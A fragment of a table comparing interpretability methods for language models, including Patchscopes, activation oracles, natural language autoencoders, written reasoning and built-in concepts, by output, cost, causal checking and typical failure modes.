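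| Patchscopes | A continuation based on one hidden state | None | No | Low | Guesses unrelated to the hidden state |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about hidden states | A fine-tuned language model | No | Moderate | Confident wrong answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | A free description of a hidden state | Two language models | Only after editing the description and steering the model | High | Invented details |
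| Finished text and reasoning | What the model chose to write down | None | Only if a researcher varies the prompt | Very low | Missing reasoning that was never written |
| Built-in concepts | The exact share of each concept in a token's score | The whole model | Yes for the last stage, no for what activated the concepts | Very high at first, then low | Taking the last stage for the whole explanation |
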